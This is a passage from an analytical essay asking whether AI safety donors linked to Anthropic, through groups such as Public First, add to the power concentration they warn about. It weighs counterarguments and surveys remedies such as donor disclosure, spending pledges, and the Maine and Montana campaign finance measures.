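4. People who warn about a danger shouldn't add to it without a justification that would satisfy someone who doesn't trust them.

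The conclusion is that safety donors should either stop or offer such a justification. They can't just say that they mean well, because the first premise already allows for good intentions. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* makes the same point about company leaders. A chief executive who wants the best for humanity can make a series of reasonable decisions that concentrate power until she can no longer deliver good outcomes.

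Some evidence for the third premise comes from people who take AI risk seriously. In 2024, an OpenAI researcher argued that the AI safety community tends to act in ways that increase its own power, whatever its members intend. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, prefers to hire and fund people who share its worries, and sometimes keeps research secret. He thought urgency explained much of this, because people who expect the rest of the world to act too late feel they must take charge. Outsiders can't easily tell such people from the merely ambitious, so they judge them by their effect on the balance of power and push back.

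His critics replied that his own employer was seeking far more power than any safety group, and that by his definition even going to a networking event might count as seeking power. He had already conceded that nobody achieves anything without some power. The networking objection is also much weaker when applied to spending $19 million on one House primary.

Other effective altruists worry that the donors all come from one professional world. Some of the people their movement sent to work at AI companies became rich and now fund the groups that are supposed to scrutinise those companies. If most donors have the same employer, friends and advisers, groups whose conclusions suit that employer will tend to grow faster than groups that want to shut it down, even if no donor tells a group what to say.

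Public First PAC had raised $4.91 million by the end of September, according to Transformer's tracker, including $1 million from its own nonprofit. Five people whom the filings list as Anthropic employees gave $3.15 million, about four-fifths of the remaining $3.91 million. A sixth large donor worked at Google DeepMind. The nonprofit's donors may be more varied, but outsiders can't check because they are unnamed.

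One version of this worry includes a test. It would gain support if, within five years, money from Anthropic shares made up more than 40 percent of AI safety nonprofits' funding and groups that want binding limits on AI companies grew more slowly than the rest. It would look wrong if most of the funding came from outside the industry and the groups' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

Critics on the left and right both expect the money to change the party that takes it. Gallagher (2026), in *Democrats Are Playing With the AI Fire*, treats both networks as industry money and cites a paper from the Institute for New Economic Thinking. The paper warns that if Democrats win and again rely on corporate patrons, another right-wing populist backlash could follow, perhaps a more extreme one. If that is right, money meant to prevent a future seizure of power could help create the political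 conditions for one, though this depends on many uncertain steps.

Writing from the right, Moynihan (2026), in *Anthropic's historic IPO will flood billions to Dems*, predicts that Democrats will stop calling for "money out of politics" once Anthropic's new billionaires start giving. She cites a Bull Moose Project count in which Democrats received 99.8 percent of political donations from Anthropic's board, founders and employees. That figure needs caution because Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, reports that co-founder Tom Brown now gives to Republican causes. But Moynihan's prediction doesn't depend on the money going to one party, since if both receive it, both have a reason to leave the rules alone.

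### Voters can still say no

Safety donors can answer that the argument uses "control" in two senses. Someone who commands an army of loyal machines controls a country, but someone who buys ads only tries to persuade voters, who can ignore her and elect somebody else two years later. Donors who reply this way deny the second premise, that donations give people the kind of control the warning is about.

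The distinction comes from the warning about concentrated power itself. A separate survey of the problem, also called *Extreme power concentration*, says power has stayed open to challenge because it has depended on many people's cooperation. It recommends keeping rivals strong enough to push back. Election spending in 2026 left rivals plenty of room to do so. Bores lost despite all the money behind him, and the industry's network lost its most expensive race of the autumn. Sledge found that the AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

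But many safety donors believe that the next few years will decide how AI turns out, and that some decisions made in that time will be permanent. 80,000 Hours worries that AI could advance too fast for elections to have much influence. A donor who believes this can't take much comfort from the next election. If the Congress she helps elect writes the law for the decisive years, voters may have no useful chance to reverse it.

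A safety donor could answer that later voters can repeal a safety law but can't vote to undo a coup or a catastrophe. That is a good argument for the law, but it doesn't show that she should have more say than other people in what the law contains.

In *The Flood*, Leicht proposes a way to spend the new money that would also make it harder to resist. He expects employees of AI companies to become very rich as the companies go public, and to find only a handful of organisations ready to take their political donations. He wants many more, with different politics and different ideas about safety: "an AI safety PAC in every backyard." He points out that opponents can easily derail a concentrated campaign for a fraction of its cost, because they have an obvious target. If safety money is everywhere, he argues, nobody has an incentive to lead the backlash.

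Part of this proposal would reduce concentration. Leicht says donors disagree about almost everything, including whether the government should take over the labs, and separate organisations would let voters and legislators hear those disagreements. But ten super PACs that all depend on one person concentrate power as much as a single one would. And if donors defend their influence on the grounds that opponents can organise against it, a plan that leaves opponents nothing to organise against weakens that defence.

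Leicht acknowledges that his plan may strike readers as undemocratic and elitist, and says he would rather have worked on campaign finance reform. He goes ahead because the money is coming anyway, "and Citizens United stands." That is a reason to manage the money well, but every donor could also use it to justify continuing to give.

Leicht also describes a case in which the safety side threatened a legislator. When Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed their bipartisan draft in June, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected with Public First, ran ads against Trahan. According to Leicht, who liked the draft, the ads ignored what the draft would do for safety, and one ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. He thinks legislators with unorthodox ideas about AI safety will learn to keep quiet. Opposing the draft was reasonable, since it would have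 frozen many state laws. But the lesson for other legislators is uncomfortably close to the one Leading the Future wanted them to learn from Bores.

### Rules that bind the donors' own companies

Another reply also denies the second premise, on the grounds that safety donors use their influence to get laws that limit what AI companies can do in private, including companies the donors own. For example, Anthropic endorsed a California law that binds it just as it binds OpenAI. If no lab can act without scrutiny as a result, the donations have spread control over AI more widely.

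Support for transparency rules fits the warning about concentrated power well. 80,000 Hours lists compulsory transparency and stronger whistleblower protection among the measures that would make it harder for a small group to take over. An executive who planned to hide loyalties in her company's models would be foolish to campaign for outside inspection of them. For Amodei and the Anthropic employees who give to Public First, this support is probably the best evidence that they aren't trying to gather power for themselves.

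Safety donors still end up with more influence over policy. A law can reduce a company's power over its models while the company's shareholders keep an unusual say in how the law works, and Anthropic has already promoted a bill of its own. Not every safety rule spreads power, either. 80,000 Hours warns that government oversight could make a takeover by a company harder but one by officials easier. Sending incident reports to the public, the states and Congress gives many people the means to object, while letting one federal office decide who may release a model gives a great deal of power to whoever controls that office. Safety donors who take their own warning seriously should prefer reporting rules where those are enough, and should want courts or Congress to check any office that controls releases.

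### Does hypocrisy make the warning wrong?

Safety donors could accept all four premises and still be right that the danger of concentrated power is real, just as a doctor who smokes can be right that smoking causes cancer. Whether AI systems could replace the soldiers who might refuse an order depends on technology and on how armies are run, not on Public First's fundraising.

The charge of hypocrisy can't refute the warning about concentrated power, but it can make people less willing to act on it. Safety advocates ask companies and governments to accept limits before anyone has abused their power. That requires trust that the limits aren't a way of moving power to the people who propose them, and large anonymous donations make that trust harder to earn.

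By the same standard, Marc Andreessen's warning that regulation would shield big AI companies from competition could be right, even though he is one of Leading the Future's largest donors.

### What happens as the fortunes grow

Anthropic's founders will probably be able to sell their shares by late 2027, shortly before the 2028 presidential primaries. Most of what they have pledged will probably go to charities, which can't pay for campaigns. But 1 percent of the roughly $28 billion they plan to keep would be about $280 million, ten times what Public First's super PACs spent in 2026. One percent of Greg Brockman's stake in OpenAI would be about $300 million.

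Nobody has announced spending on that scale for AI policy, but there is a precedent for it. Shultz reports that Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, gave at least $276 million to help Republicans between July and mid-October. That is more than three times what both sides of the AI fight spent on federal races.

Anthropic and its staff also seek political influence in other ways. *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) describes gifts to candidates and committees while the state's lawmakers were considering AI safety rules. In October the company announced a programme to advise presidential candidates on AI. It wants to reach "every serious candidate and elected official, in both parties" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*). Advice is less troubling than attack ads, and candidates need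 to learn about AI from someone, but few of the people affected by AI policy can offer a briefing to every serious presidential candidate.

Larger fortunes would put the most strain on the reply that voters can still say no. In the earlier worked example, a legislator who backed a popular bill ended up 1 point ahead: she gained 2 points from voters, lost 4 to the industry's threat and won back 3 through the safety donors' pledge. Suppose that both sides multiply their spending by *k* and that the effects grow in proportion. Her total becomes

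2 − 4*k* + 3*k* = 2 − *k*

If both sides double their spending, she breaks even. If both triple it, she loses a point by supporting a bill that her constituents want. The ratio between the two sides' spending is unchanged, but the gap between them has grown while the voters' 2 points have stayed the same. The effect of ads probably grows more slowly than spending, so it would take more than a doubling to cancel out those 2 points. Still, a balance between rich donors that protects voters at one level of spending can stop protecting them at a higher one.

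AI could also make each dollar more effective. The experiments on campaign ads and canvassing found small effects, but they tested messages that people wrote and delivered. *Extreme power concentration* cites a British government study in which AI models were more persuasive in conversation than expert canvassers. If campaigns can hold millions of such conversations cheaply, the earlier experiments may understate how much influence money can buy.

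The argument about rules that bind every lab holds up better, because an audit requirement doesn't become weaker when the company's shareholders get richer. But richer shareholders have more at stake in the requirement's exact wording and more ability to influence it.

### What would show good faith

A donor who wants to satisfy people who distrust her could accept limits that would bind her even if she turned out to be wrong or selfish. Some of these limits need no change in the law.

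Disclosure is the easiest step. Public First Action could publish the names of everyone whose money reaches its super PACs before the vote. It accuses Leading the Future of hiding its real aims, but in Transformer's view this criticism was much weaker while Public First Action kept its own donors secret. Anthropic has done better with its own money. It announced both of its gifts and says they cannot be used in federal, state or local elections (Anthropic, 2026). That is a real restriction, even though the gifts helped the nonprofit in other ways.

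A spending cap would test whether donors only want to offset their opponents. Brad Carson has already promised to answer Leading the Future's spending, and he could also promise never to outspend his opponents. In New York, Public First and its allies spent far more than their opponents did.

The two networks could also agree to stay out of a race. In 2012, the Massachusetts Senate candidates Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren signed a "People's Pledge". If an outside group ran ads that helped one of them, that candidate's campaign had to give half the ads' cost to a charity of the opponent's choice. Brown had to pay twice, and outside groups mostly kept off television. The pledge worked because both candidates signed it. A safety donor would risk very little by offering such a deal, because she could keep spending if Leading the Future refused.

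Broad membership is harder to create. Among the larger groups, Guardrails Alliance, which has union funding, has gone furthest towards it. It launched with $5 million, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). But the parents and programmers who donate have no vote on how it is run unless the group gives them one, and without a full donor list it is hard to say how much of the money comes from people like them.

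Donors could also support laws that limit everyone's political spending. This is a good test because donors usually excuse their spending by saying they can't stop while their opponents continue, and a limit on both sides would remove that disadvantage. But Transformer observes that Public First Action's concern is preventing AI risk, not cleaning up American politics. The clearest link between the two causes is Lawrence Lessig, who has represented OpenAI employees who wanted to speak publicly about risks, supported California's first AI safety bill and spent years trying to limit super PACs.

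Democracy vouchers have the best record in court. Since 2017, Seattle has sent residents four $25 vouchers each city election to give to candidates who accept spending limits. Washington's highest court upheld the scheme unanimously in 2019. Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen (2022) estimated that it more than quadrupled the number of donors in a race. But vouchers don't restrict spending by outside groups. Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a business committee in Seattle's 2019 council elections, although most of the candidates it backed lost.

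Maine voters tried to limit super PACs in November 2024. They approved a ballot measure that bars anyone from giving a political committee more than $5,000 a year for independent spending on state or local candidates, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine. A federal version would have cut Daniel Ziegler's gifts to Dream NYC from $790,000 to $5,000, and the $25 million gifts to Leading the Future to the same limit. Donors could still give to many committees, because the cap applies to each one separately.

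The court permanently blocked Maine's law in July 2025, holding that *Citizens United* rules out such caps, according to *Dinner Table Action v. Schneider* (2025) by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had asked the court to block the law. Equal Citizens (2025), Lessig's organisation, defends the law as an ordinary contribution limit aimed at corrupt deals. The question is still open because the Supreme Court has never reviewed the lower-court decision that created super PACs, as the Bangor Daily News (2025) notes. The law's defenders appealed, and the case was still pending in August 2026. They have reason to worry about the Supreme Court, which voted 6–3 in June to overturn a 2001 precedent on party spending, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Limits on Political Party Coordinated Expenditures* (2026).

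Montana's reformers tried to avoid *Citizens United*. Corporations have only the powers that state law grants them, so the reformers' initiative would stop granting them the power to spend on politics. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025) explains that this would cover federal as well as state races. It would also end dark money in Montana, because nonprofits such as 501(c)(4)s are corporations too. The state's supreme court unanimously dismissed a challenge from business groups, News From The States reported, and officials certified the measure for the November 2026 ballot. In a 2025 poll commissioned by Issue One, which supports the plan, 74 percent of Montana voters were in favour and 11 percent against.

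A law of this kind would still have to survive in federal court. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down Montana's century-old ban on corporate election spending without hearing oral argument. Such a law would rest on a different legal theory, but a judge could still see it as the same ban.

The Montana plan is an unusually good test of AI donors because it would affect the two networks so differently. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans could still spend their own money, whereas Public First's super PACs get about 86 percent of theirs from a nonprofit corporation. A safety donor who campaigned for the plan would therefore give up more than her opponents would.
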